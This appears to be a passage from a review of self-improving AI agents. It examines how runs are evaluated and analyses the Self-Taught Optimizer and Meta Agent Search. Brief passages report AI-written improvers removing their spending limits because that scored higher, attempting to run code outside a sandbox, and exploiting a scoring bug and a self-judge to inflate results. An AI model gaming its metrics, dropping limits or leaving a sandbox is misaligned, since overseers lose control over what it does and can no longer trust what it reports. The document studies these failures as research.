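A self-editing run makes many model calls, and the original agent might do just as well if it used them to try each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and gave each method a budget of five. In harness evolution, a separate "meta agent" revised the agent's scaffold from round to round. In parallel sampling, the scaffold stayed the same, the agent attempted every task five times, and the task's own tests identified an attempt that worked.

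Averaged over three models, the original scaffold solved 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt and the evolved scaffold 69.7%, while parallel sampling reached 82.0%. This comparison favours sampling because it used tests to identify correct answers, which someone with a new task rarely has. Wang and colleagues also ran it without the tests, so the model had to choose among its own attempts. Sampling still scored highest, at 72.3%, and the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%.

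The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games whose rules the player has to discover. A version that revised its scaffold during each game scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, while an agent with a fixed scaffold and the same budget of 2,000 actions scored 43.3. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Some of the tools the agents wrote, such as one for comparing successive frames, let them win games that no other configuration had won. Wang and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold adds little on Terminal-Bench because most of its solvable tasks need only a shell and a basic prompt. Self-editing can therefore help even when budgets are equal, but when they aren't, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better scaffold or from more attempts.

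Spending per task matters as well as spending on the search. An edited agent that calls the model ten times per task may beat one that calls it once, even if it is no better designed. Srikanth and colleagues prevented this by giving every version of their agent the same amount of money per task for model calls and running code. Few results from different papers are comparable in this way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists differences in budgets, prompts, tools and models, and concludes that a true like-for-like comparison "remains infeasible at present".

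### The swap test

Chen and colleagues use the term "swap test" for a comparison that isolates the improver by giving an early and a late version of it the same starting agent and the same budget. The experimenter then scores the agents they produce on tasks not used in the search. In SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, one program is both agent and improver, so the experimenter would have the seed and a late agent each edit a copy of the seed's code.

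A swap test can detect a better improver even when the benchmark curve is flat. If the current agent already solves the easy tasks, a more skilful improver may raise that agent's score very little but would improve the seed agent more than the previous improver would.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In one, both improvers receive the same record of past attempts, so the test measures how well they use it. In the other, each improver gathers its own evidence within equal limits, so the test also measures how well they gather it. In both versions, the later improver should make the agent better than it was before, because it could outscore the earlier improver just by doing less damage.

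A few recent projects have run such tests, with mixed results. *FreeEvolve* (2026) compared three versions of the written "evolution skill" that its improver follows: the original, a rewrite by a model that had seen no results, and a version developed through completed rounds of experience. Each started from an identical fresh agent with the same resources. The experienced version beat the original by 6.9 points on average. It also beat the rewrite in every environment, so a general tidying of the instructions doesn't explain its advantage.

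The ranking was less clear in *RSIFlow* (2026), where successive versions of an improver worked on the same agent and the best version depended on the domain. The initial version raised the agent's question-answering score from 34.5 to 44.6 but left its coding score almost unchanged, at 48.3. A swap test in a single domain could therefore misrepresent an improver's overall ability.

Srikanth and colleagues used one of the agents AIDE² had discovered as the improver. It kept producing rewrites that the system accepted, but they could not decisively distinguish its performance from that of the human-engineered improver. They blamed noise in both loops and the prohibitive cost of more runs.

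In the invented runs at the start of this section, the improver in run B ends up 4 points better than the one in run A. If each rewrite is scored on 50 tasks with an even chance of success, an experimenter would need about 57 rewrites from each improver, or 5,700 task attempts, to make that difference twice its standard error. This would establish only one improvement. Chen and colleagues require repeated swap tests, with growing differences and full costs, before they accept a claim that an improver's gains compound.

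### Fresh tasks for the winner

Testing on fresh tasks corrects for both the winner's luck and its fit to the tasks used in the search. Sun and colleagues point out that when a search reuses one set of tasks, later candidates respond to earlier scores and gradually come to fit those tasks. Standard corrections for repeated testing account for the luck but not for this gradual fitting.

To measure how often selection rules accept bad changes, they imitated the rules of several systems on a problem that needs little compute, in which a model spent 200 rounds tuning a program that classifies forest cover. A rule modelled on SICA's, using 2,000 evaluation examples, accepted about 370 changes over 30 runs, and 72 of these brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. A rule modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine's accepted about 190 changes, of which 34 brought no improvement.

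The final programs were still better than the original, by 6.4 and 3.9 points, and scores on the reused examples overstated those gains by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. So the useless changes did little harm here. But a coding agent might be scored on 50 tasks rather than 2,000 examples, and luck affects scores much more on a smaller set. Sun and colleagues' own method reports only whether a change was accepted, not its score, and requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. It accepted no useless changes and finished 7.0 points ahead of the original program.

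Wang and colleagues checked for overfitting by evolving a scaffold on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, choosing a version using another 10, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. They interpret this as a sign of severe overfitting, but the evidence is too weak to show this. In the earlier experiment, the evolved scaffold gained only about two points even on the tasks used to tune it, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a difference of that size.

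Fresh tasks cannot correct some grading errors. For example, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same.

### Repeated runs

One lucky edit early in a search can affect every later round. Scoring the final agent several times measures only the noise in its score, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole search from the seed to measure the effect of this luck. The three AIDE² runs accepted seven, four and two rewrites, and a reader who knew only about the run with seven would expect too much of the method.

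*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the runs of two systems that write notes after each task and consult them later. On 180 web-browsing tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst of three runs without notes were 4.4 points apart. With a note-taking system called ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. Taking notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases across both systems and all the groups of tasks.

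Across all of WebArena, the benchmark that includes the GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without notes, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without notes. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which may have let the agent collect useful notes before it reached the hard ones. These systems edit their notes and not their code, but an agent that edits its code also builds on whatever happened to work early on.

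Three runs are better than one, but they can confirm only large effects. If the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two sets of three runs must differ by about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding runs takes a lot of computation. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), repeating one benchmark-driven search takes about 800 task evaluations, each of which can involve many model calls.

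### Unseen kinds of task and other models

Tests on unfamiliar tasks sometimes show that an evolved agent has got worse. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), four systems evolved on 38 scientific modelling tasks and then tried 20 new ones. Two improved by 1.4% and 1.1%, and the other two declined by 1.6% and 3.3%.

In one of the failures, the task was to predict carbon dioxide flux in a new year from that year's weather, with three earlier years as training data. The evolved agents tested their candidate models by leaving out one year at a time, which was a sensible guard against overfitting on the tasks they had evolved on. On this task, it led them to a model that ignored the weather, and they scored below all three runs of the original agent, which had used the weather data.

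Srikanth and colleagues tested two of AIDE²'s agents, one from the middle of the run and the final one, on four outside benchmarks. One benchmark covered weather forecasting, a subject absent from the search. Both agents beat the original agent on all four. The final agent scored higher than the mid-run agent on two benchmarks and lower on the other two, so the last version in a chain isn't always the best choice for a new purpose.

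To test whether the evolved scaffold still helps when the model changes, the experimenter runs both the evolved and original scaffolds on the new model and compares their scores. Without the original scaffold's score, a gain that came only from a stronger model could be wrongly attributed to the evolved scaffold.

All these transfer tests examine the final agent, and AIDE² passed them with an improver that never changed. Testing whether an improver's skill transfers requires running the improver itself in a new domain. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces a measure for this, improvement@k, which is how much an improver can raise a given agent's performance by producing up to k new versions. On a task of grading olympiad-level mathematics, the initial improver made no progress in 50 rounds, with a median score of 0 over five runs. Improvers carried over from earlier runs made substantial progress.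 This is good evidence that something useful transferred, but because the initial score was zero, it is hard to tell whether the improvers kept getting better or made one crucial discovery.

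## The Self-Taught Optimizer: an improver applied to its own code

STOP consists of a short program, called the improver, and a loop that runs the improver on its own source code. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first version, the seed improver, by hand. Like the four-line `improve` function, it gets one batch of candidates from the model and returns the best. Its prompt describes the model as an expert programmer and calls for a "novel and non-trivial" idea, followed by code that implements it.

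### How STOP scores an improver

A task in STOP is a pair $(u, s)$, where $s$ is a starting program and $u$ is the utility, a function that scores any program offered as a replacement. An improver $I$ takes both, along with the language model $L$, and returns a new program $I(u, s, L)$. The score of the improver itself is the average score of the programs it returns over a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

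This average is the meta-utility. Since it scores an improver just as $u$ scores any other program, an improver can use it to work on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

$I_{t-1}$ appears twice on the right, first as the program being run and then as the text that program tries to improve. The loop runs for a preset number of rounds and returns the last improver.

When GPT-4 rewrites an improver, its prompt describes the meta-utility as an average over some tasks but doesn't include the tasks, so it can't write an improver with the answer to a particular task built in.

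The meta-utility rewards improvers that write good task programs, while the loop needs improvers that write good improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected these skills to go together. They point out that it is hard even to define skill at improving improvers without going in a circle, and in an appendix they sketch a way out that relies on repeated coin flips. It applies to a program $M$ that needs no starting solution:

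$$U(M) = \lambda\,\tilde{u}(M) + (1-\lambda)\,U(M')$$

$U(M)$ is the expected score of an improver $M$. With probability $\lambda$, the score is $\tilde{u}(M)$, the average on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, $M$ writes a successor $M'$ with the goal of maximising $U$, and the same rule is applied to $M'$ to get the score. If $\lambda$ is 1/2, half of the weight goes to $M$'s own work on tasks, a quarter to its successor's, an eighth to the next successor's, and so on. The experiments used the simpler meta-utility $\hat{u}$, which gives no weight to successors.

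### One round, step by step

In the main experiment, the first round goes as follows:

1. The seed improver sends GPT-4 its own source code and the description of the meta-utility. GPT-4 returns several rewritten improvers.
2. Each rewritten improver works on the same task five times. Each time, it asks GPT-4 for better task programs and returns one of them.
3. The utility function runs each returned program on 20 problems and records its accuracy. The average over the five attempts is the rewritten improver's meta-utility.
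4. The seed improver returns the rewrite with the highest meta-utility, which becomes $I_1$.
5. In the second round, $I_1$ rewrites its own code. It may use a different procedure from the seed improver's.

In step 4, the seed improver chooses only among the new rewrites, so the best of them replaces the current version even when all of them are worse.

The version of the meta-utility that Zelikman and colleagues print with their sandbox experiment allows each round to score up to 25 rewrites, each on five copies of the task, with up to 25 model responses per copy. That is a maximum of 3,125 responses, close to the 3,000 or so GPT-4 calls per round they report for the main experiment.

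### Learning parity with noise

The task in that experiment is learning parity with noise. Each problem has a hidden subset of the positions in a ten-bit string. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The program gets 100 labelled strings, with about 5% of the labels wrong, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings. Zelikman and colleagues chose the task because it is hard, quick to score and not very well known, so GPT-4 was less likely to have seen a solution.

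Guessing scores 50%, but ten bits have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all. The correct subset agrees with about 95 of the 100 labels, and a wrong one with about 50. An improver therefore scores well if it gets GPT-4 to write something like this exhaustive search, without bugs and within the time limit.

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 problems not used in the search. The seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over the five runs rose in each of the first three rounds. They note that a single run's score may not rise every round, because model output varies and because an improver that is better at parity may be worse at rewriting itself.

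The paper also tests two simpler methods, with ten runs each. In the chain-of-thought baseline, the seed improver makes one attempt and never calls the scoring function. This baseline averaged 57.7% when its program ran without an error, and 49.6% with errors counted. The greedy baseline requests as many programs as it can, picks the best, and starts again from there until its budget runs out. It averaged 64.2%.

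The greedy baseline is the more useful comparison because the seed improver stops after one batch and leaves much of its budget unused. Repeating the seed improver's method gains about three points, from 61% to 64.2%. A rewritten improver therefore has to score above 64.2% before any of its gain can be attributed to its design and not just to using up the budget. Zelikman and colleagues report both baselines "for reference" and don't test statistically whether the rewritten improvers beat them.

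Self-improvement lowered average scores when Zelikman and colleagues ran the same experiment 25 times with each of two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies replaced random strings in a program, with a low probability per line. This often left a short parity program working but broke the longer improver. Some of GPT-3.5's other improvers accidentally returned their input unchanged, which ended progress. Mixtral's performance declined more slowly because most of its edits were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

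GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious programs, which timed out more often. One trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. Some of GPT-4's later gains may therefore have come from avoiding timeouts, which were less of a problem for GPT-3.5.

### The improvers that GPT-4 wrote

The most common strategy in GPT-4's improvers was beam search, which keeps the best few programs found so far and asks the model to improve each of them. Others used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end, but does so less often as the search goes on. Still others rewrote a program one function at a time, or treated the choice among sampled programs as a bandit problem, in which each option has an uncertain payoff.

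Many of the ideas failed. Several genetic algorithms changed random characters or joined halves of two programs at arbitrary points, which almost always breaks code. One local search tried swapping round brackets for square ones. The better genetic algorithms asked the model to make the changes.

These search methods were already known, and Zelikman and colleagues claim only that applying them automatically to the code around a language model is new. Beam search resembles Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that researchers published after this GPT-4 version's training data ends, so the model probably did not copy it.

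Zelikman and colleagues print one improver as it stood after ten rounds, with edits that built on each other. The first round made the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's responses vary, depend on the number of calls. The second added a rule for stopping early. The seventh introduced random switching between exploring new ideas and refining known ones, and the eighth added a counter to track which was working. Such a large change so late was unusual. They found that the creativity and scale of the changes generally declined over the rounds, and that later changes were mostly refinements such as caching.

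Some high scores came from faults in the experiment. The first version of the parity utility counted matching predictions and divided by the number of test strings. This fails if a program returns its predictions in an array of the wrong shape. For example, if 20 predictions are in a column instead of a row, the numerical library NumPy compares every prediction with every label. About 200 of the 400 comparisons match by chance, and dividing by 20 gives an accuracy of 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues saw an "accuracy" of over 1,000% from this kind of error. Their published utility function flattens both arrays before comparing them.

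The Self-Taught Optimizer's limits on model calls were at first part of the seed improver's prompt. Rewrites often left these limits out, and the search selected rewrites that ignored them because they scored better. In a separate test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote improvers that would have run code outside a protective sandbox in fewer than 1% of attempts.

### Transfer to five other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues prove a bound on how far the meta-utility on $n$ randomly drawn tasks can stray from the average over all tasks of that kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every improver of up to $l$ characters is less than

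$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different characters. For programs of up to 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, an error below 0.1 requires about 920,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of one task. The bound covers the worst case, so real errors may be much smaller, but it offers no support for the claim that STOP's improvers work more widely. That claim depends on the transfer experiment.

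For this experiment, Zelikman and colleagues picked one of the better-performing improvers from the parity runs, which had been through four rounds, and applied it to five new tasks without changing it:

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance (a programming-contest puzzle) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities at sites) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
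| 3-SAT (satisfying a set of logical clauses) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver won on all five tasks. It was chosen for its parity results, so its selection doesn't bias these scores. But the experiment shows what one of the better runs can produce, rather than a typical run.

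The gain on quadratic assignment may have been small because the starting program, which GPT-4 had written, already used simulated annealing and so left less room for improvement.

Zelikman and colleagues print the improver's code, which is simpler than the list of strategies might suggest. Leaving out a cache that avoids scoring the same program twice, it does roughly this:

```python
def improve(solution, score, model):
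    candidates = []
    for temperature in [0.4, 0.7, 1.0]:
        candidates += ask_for_batch(model, solution, temperature)
    return max(candidates, key=score)
```

The original also has a line that computes new temperatures from the scores, but the loop never uses them. In practice, the improver requests three batches at different temperatures, while the seed improver requests one.

Both improvers had the same spending limit, but the improved one could examine up to three times as many candidates. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose each candidate for the 3-SAT task either solves it completely or fails. If one batch succeeds 21.2% of the time, at least one of three batches will succeed $1 - 0.788^3$, or about 51%, of the time. Under this assumption, the extra candidates account for a little over half of the gain from 21.2% to 75.1%. The rest may come from the range of temperatures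 or from luck. The greedy baseline would have helped separate these explanations, but the transfer results don't include it.

Using more of an available budget is a sensible change that an engineer might well have made. It was also easy to find starting from the seed improver.

### Grades

| Condition | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Met | GPT-4 rewrote the search procedure, and the new improver made the next rewrite |
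| Persistence | Met | Later rounds ran the changed improver, and one improver went on to five new tasks |
| Generality | Partly met | Large gains on four unused tasks and a doubtful one on the fifth |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The system chose its edits and which to keep, but people set the aim |
| Sustained returns | Partly met, with GPT-4 only | Later improvers did better from the same start, but no experiment isolates their effect on later rounds |

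The grade for meta-level change applies only to the scaffold, because the model's weights, the meta-utility and the number of rounds all stayed fixed. With GPT-3.5, harmful edits persisted.

Generality is a close call, and the rule for borderline evidence favours the lower grade. A grader who accepts the 1.5-point gain on quadratic assignment as real could reasonably say "met", but Zelikman and colleagues give no margin of error for the transfer scores. All five tasks are also small puzzles that a computer can score almost instantly. The runs with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral don't show whether GPT-4's improvers would help another model, because each model wrote its own improvers, and nobody tested that transfer.

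On autonomy, people set the aim and also intervened between runs. They tried several seed prompts, repaired the parity utility, moved the budget limits and picked the improver for the transfer experiment. Within a run, the improver chose which rewrite to keep.

The grade for sustained returns is the most debatable. STOP's parity curve is more informative than an ordinary score curve because every improver gets the same poor starting program and the same budget. The rise with GPT-4 is therefore evidence that the improvers got better at improving parity programs. Chen and colleagues examined eight established works that claim a better improver and found that only STOP compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points. They coded STOP's result as "mixed", which fits a rise with GPT-4 and a fall with the other two models.

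This falls short of "met" because an improver that writes better parity programs may be no better at rewriting improvers. The seed improver might also have done just as well if it had made every rewrite itself:

$$I_t = I_0(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

In this control, the original improver does the rewriting in every round, while the text it rewrites still changes from round to round. If scores rose as fast as in the real runs, the gains would come from GPT-4 revising the same text several times, and self-application would add nothing. Zelikman and colleagues ran neither this control nor a swap test in which the task was to rewrite an improver.

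A longer run would not settle the question. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), which discusses STOP among systems that improve code with a frozen model, shows that if every round raises a score that has a fixed maximum, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. STOP's parity score starts at 61%, so it can rise by at most 39 points, however good the improver becomes.

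Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that what an agent can do may change from stage to stage even if its model is frozen, because a new tool may make further changes possible. The model would still impose a ceiling eventually. They propose testing this by adding capabilities to a scaffold one at a time while keeping the model the same, then measuring the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve in many tries. They have not run the experiment, and their argument assumes both that the ceiling exists and that the scaffold can extend what the agent can do.

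### The title and the disclaimers

Zelikman and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. In the introduction, they describe the work as a more modest and specific application of older ideas about recursive self-improvement. The abstract of the 2023 workshop version refers to "proof-of-concept experiments". In the ethics statement, they say they do not believe STOP's scaffolds are better than those experts write by hand.

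The paper's list of contributions is bolder, describing a system that "can successfully recursively improve itself" with GPT-4. That is accurate in the sense that an improver rewrote its own code and then scored higher on parity, but the experiments don't show that each improvement made the next one easier. Most of the disclaimers concern the frozen model. A less prominent one, that the meta-utility measures an improver's quality "only indirectly", matters more for judging the results because it would apply even if the model's weights had changed.

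### Later extensions

Zelikman and colleagues warned that their experiments depended on a closed model that might be withdrawn, which makes exact replication difficult. Two projects from 2025 developed related designs but did not repeat the parity experiment.

*Generalizable Heuristic Generation Through LLMs with Meta-Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies STOP's central idea, an optimiser that takes its own code as input, to delivery routes and packing problems, for which exact solutions take too long to compute. Its system stores the ten best optimisers found so far and draws on them when it writes new ones, whereas STOP keeps a single improver and can lose a good one. It also scores each optimiser on several tasks, with more weight on larger problems. The paper reports state-of-the-art results, particularly on problems of a different size from those used in training. These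 results concern the route and packing methods that the optimisers produced, so they don't establish that later optimisers were better at writing their successors.

*metaTextGrad* (2025) describes a fixed meta-optimiser that prompts a language model to rewrite a separate optimiser, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the best so far. To the extent that the score is reliable, this protects against the kind of decline that occurred when STOP used GPT-3.5. But the optimiser never takes over rewriting itself, so even a large gain would not improve the meta-optimiser.

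## Meta Agent Search: a fixed designer of new agents

Meta Agent Search has a fixed improver, the meta agent, which designs new agents but never edits itself. Hu and colleagues present it as an early example of a research area they call Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS). Other researchers often call the algorithm itself ADAS. Hu and colleagues argue that learned components usually replace hand-made ones in machine learning, and they expect the same to happen with agents.

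### How the meta agent designs an agent

Every agent in the search is one Python function called `forward`, which takes a question and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles model calls and formats prompts. An agent that criticises and corrects its own answer looks roughly like this:

```python
def forward(self, task):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
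    critic = FM_Module(['feedback'], 'Critic')
    thinking, answer = solver([task], 'Think step by step, then answer.')
    feedback = critic([task, answer], 'Find mistakes in this answer.')
    thinking, answer = solver([task, answer] + feedback, 'Correct the answer.')
    return answer
```

Each use of `solver` or `critic` is one model call, so this agent makes three calls per question. The meta agent can write any Python code in the function, which lets it change the whole workflow as well as the prompts.

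Each iteration has five steps:

1. The meta agent reads the archive, which contains the earlier agents and their scores. The archive normally starts with five or seven well-known hand-made designs.
2. It describes an "interestingly new" agent and writes the `forward` function.
3. It reviews its design twice. The first review compares the design with the archive and calls for a different one if it isn't novel enough. The second checks the code against a list of common mistakes that people compiled.
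4. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
5. The agent and its score go into the archive, even if the score is poor.

The meta agent was GPT-4o. The agents it designed used the cheaper GPT-3.5 because running them accounts for most of the cost of a search.

### One design from the ARC run

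An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Hu and colleagues had the agents write the rule as a program, which a tool could test on the example pairs. They used only puzzles with small grids, 20 for validation and 60 for testing, and ran the search for 25 iterations.

In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote a design that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best. It reused this pattern in many later designs. In iteration 5 it added several kinds of feedback, in iteration 11 "experts" that judge traits such as efficiency and simplicity, and in iteration 12 simulated human feedback. None of these ideas scored well at first, but the meta agent later combined them into the best agent of the run, which it named the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent".

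This agent writes five programs and discards any that fail on every example pair. Each surviving program gets comments from a simulated human reviewer and three experts, and the agent then refines it three times. A final model call takes the three programs that pass the most examples and writes the answer. The agent can make 41 model calls on one puzzle.

One line of the printed code has a serious bug. It is supposed to remove repetition from the feedback, but it splits the text into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. "The loop skips the last row" might become "row skips last The loop the". The refinement step therefore receives jumbled words, and neither of the meta agent's reviews fixed this. Hu and colleagues credit the complex feedback mechanism with refining answers more effectively. The extra attempts and the tests on example pairs may have mattered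 more, but they report no results for the agent without the feedback.

### Scores against hand-made agents

The best ARC agent found by the search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-made agent, which combines five answers. The comparison favours the search because the winning agent could make about eight times as many model calls, and because Hu and colleagues picked their top three ARC agents by test score, so those scores are partly luck.

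Each of the other four benchmarks had its own search of 30 iterations. The validation sets had 128 questions and the test sets 800, except on GPQA, which had 32 for validation and 166 for testing. The last column of the table comes from searches that started without any hand-made designs.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Automatic prompt optimiser | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
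|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far larger than the noise from the choice of test questions, but those on MMLU and GPQA are small enough to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the MMLU and GPQA questions, which no scaffold can supply. Yin and colleagues later compared Gödel Agent's results with these scores.

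The paper's margins of error account for variation across test questions but not for variation between repeated searches. On MGSM, the two searches ended 14 points apart. Hu and colleagues suggest that starting from scratch encouraged the meta agent to explore more widely, but two searches starting from the same archive might also have differed a lot.

Later runs produced smaller gains. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran the method three times per benchmark with the same two models and number of iterations as the original paper. On average, the search beat the best starting agent by 2.8 points on MGSM and 7.1 on DROP, compared with 14.4 and 13.6 in the original. On GPQA, it scored slightly below the best starting agent.

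### Transfer to other subjects and models

Hu and colleagues took the top three agents from the MGSM search and tested them unchanged on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems in English, the best of them scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-made agent. It also led by 13.2 points on GSM-Hard, a harder version.

Outside mathematics, the results were mixed. All three agents beat every hand-made agent on DROP, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. Only one beat the best hand-made agent on MMLU, and all three scored below it on GPQA. According to one caption in the paper, the discovered agents nevertheless "consistently outperform the baselines across all domains". The appendix describes the GPQA result more cautiously, as a match.

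The paper makes a similar claim about transfer between models. With GPT-4o, the top three ARC agents scored 30.0%, 32.3% and 37.0%, all above the 23.0% of the best hand-made agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of them reached 48.3%, but the agent that ranked first with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7%, just below the hand-made Self-Refine agent's 39.3%. It also scored lower than Self-Refine with Claude 3 Haiku. The search can find designs that work with several models, but an agent's rank with one model is a poor guide to its rank with another.

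In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave Meta Agent Search a harder test. They had it and two other methods design agents for AIME, an American mathematics competition, selecting agents on the 2024 questions and testing them on the 2025 ones. The agents from all three methods scored lower than a simple hand-made agent that uses majority voting, which means asking the model the same question several times and returning the most common answer. Scores for the automatically designed agents fell by more than 10 points between the two years, while the majority-voting agent's score fell by about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a drop for every agent.

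Gideoni and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy selection. When they rescored the chosen agents ten times each, even the validation scores were lower than those recorded during the search. One of the two other methods just samples designs independently. When the researchers added a second, longer evaluation for its most promising candidates, it found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

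### Whether a growing archive changes the designer

Let $M$ be the meta agent, $A_t$ the archive after $t$ iterations, $a_{t+1}$ the next agent and $s_{t+1}$ its score. Then

$$a_{t+1} = M(A_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup \{(a_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\}$$

$M$ has no subscript because it is fixed, like the improver $I$ in Yin and colleagues' notation. But one could treat the meta agent and its archive as a single improver, $M_t$, which changes at every step.

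There is a decent case for doing so. A frozen model's behaviour depends on its prompt, and the archive is part of the meta agent's prompt. Under the grading rules, a system that edits its improver's instructions already earns "partly met", and a model receives both edited instructions and new archive entries as text. Language models can also pick up a method from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Hu and colleagues write that their method uses in-context learning to "learn to learn", and they cite the ARC run as evidence.

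This reading would count almost any search with a memory as self-modification, including a simple program that records which settings it has tried. The thirtieth iteration of Meta Agent Search follows the same instructions as the first, with more examples to read. Deleting the added examples would restore the original designer exactly. The "thought" that the meta agent writes with each design is a borderline element, since it includes insights about what to try next. If the archive kept these notes and later iterations followed them, the grade would be "partly met". But Hu and colleagues describe the archive as storing agents and scores, and they don't report any effect of such notes.

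Whatever one calls the change, an experiment can show whether it makes a better designer. El and colleagues varied what the meta agent could see. In the cumulative condition, it saw all earlier designs, as in the original algorithm. In the parallel condition, it saw only the seven starting agents, so it could not learn from anything it had designed. In the evolutionary condition, it saw the seven best agents so far. These are the test scores of the agents with the best validation scores, averaged over three runs:

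| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta agent the full archive (the cumulative condition) gave worse results than hiding its own designs from it (the parallel condition). Most of the difference comes from MGSM. Without that benchmark, the parallel condition leads by only 1.3 points on average, which is too little to distinguish from noise with three runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a full archive does harm in general, but better evidence that it doesn't help much, since the cumulative condition scored lower on all four benchmarks.

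El and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary condition improves performance further. This is true of the scores they used to select agents, where the best 15 designs averaged 53.1, against 51.2 in the parallel condition. But the evolutionary condition scored slightly lower on the test questions, so even a well-chosen set of earlier designs has no clear advantage over having none.

The study doesn't establish why the full archive did badly. The archive makes the prompt longer, includes many poor designs, and gives the meta agent more designs to differ from, which may push it towards needless complexity. Agents from the cumulative condition did cost the most to run. Showing the meta agent seven randomly chosen earlier designs would help separate these explanations. Robeyns and colleagues noticed a related problem with SICA's archive, where early ideas strongly influenced later ones and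 a poor first idea often led to weak variations.

Better information about each design might also help. The original meta agent receives a score but not a list of the questions an agent got wrong. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), whose authors include Hu and Clune, describes a meta agent that is also fixed but samples designs from its archive and reads selected logs of their successes and failures.

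### Diversity and cost

A search produces dozens of agents but normally delivers only one. If the others could solve different questions, a system might send each question to the agent best suited to it. El and colleagues checked for such differences by using cosine similarity to compare which questions each agent solved. The agents mostly succeeded on the same questions. Similarity was lowest in the cumulative condition and generally highest in the evolutionary one, as one would expect when every new design has the same few successful parents.

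Cosine similarity makes good agents look more alike. If two agents each solve a random 70% of the questions, their similarity is about 0.7. If they each solve a random 30%, it is about 0.3, though the agents are equally unrelated. This may partly explain why the weaker cumulative agents looked more diverse. El and colleagues acknowledge the bias but found similar trends with another measure.

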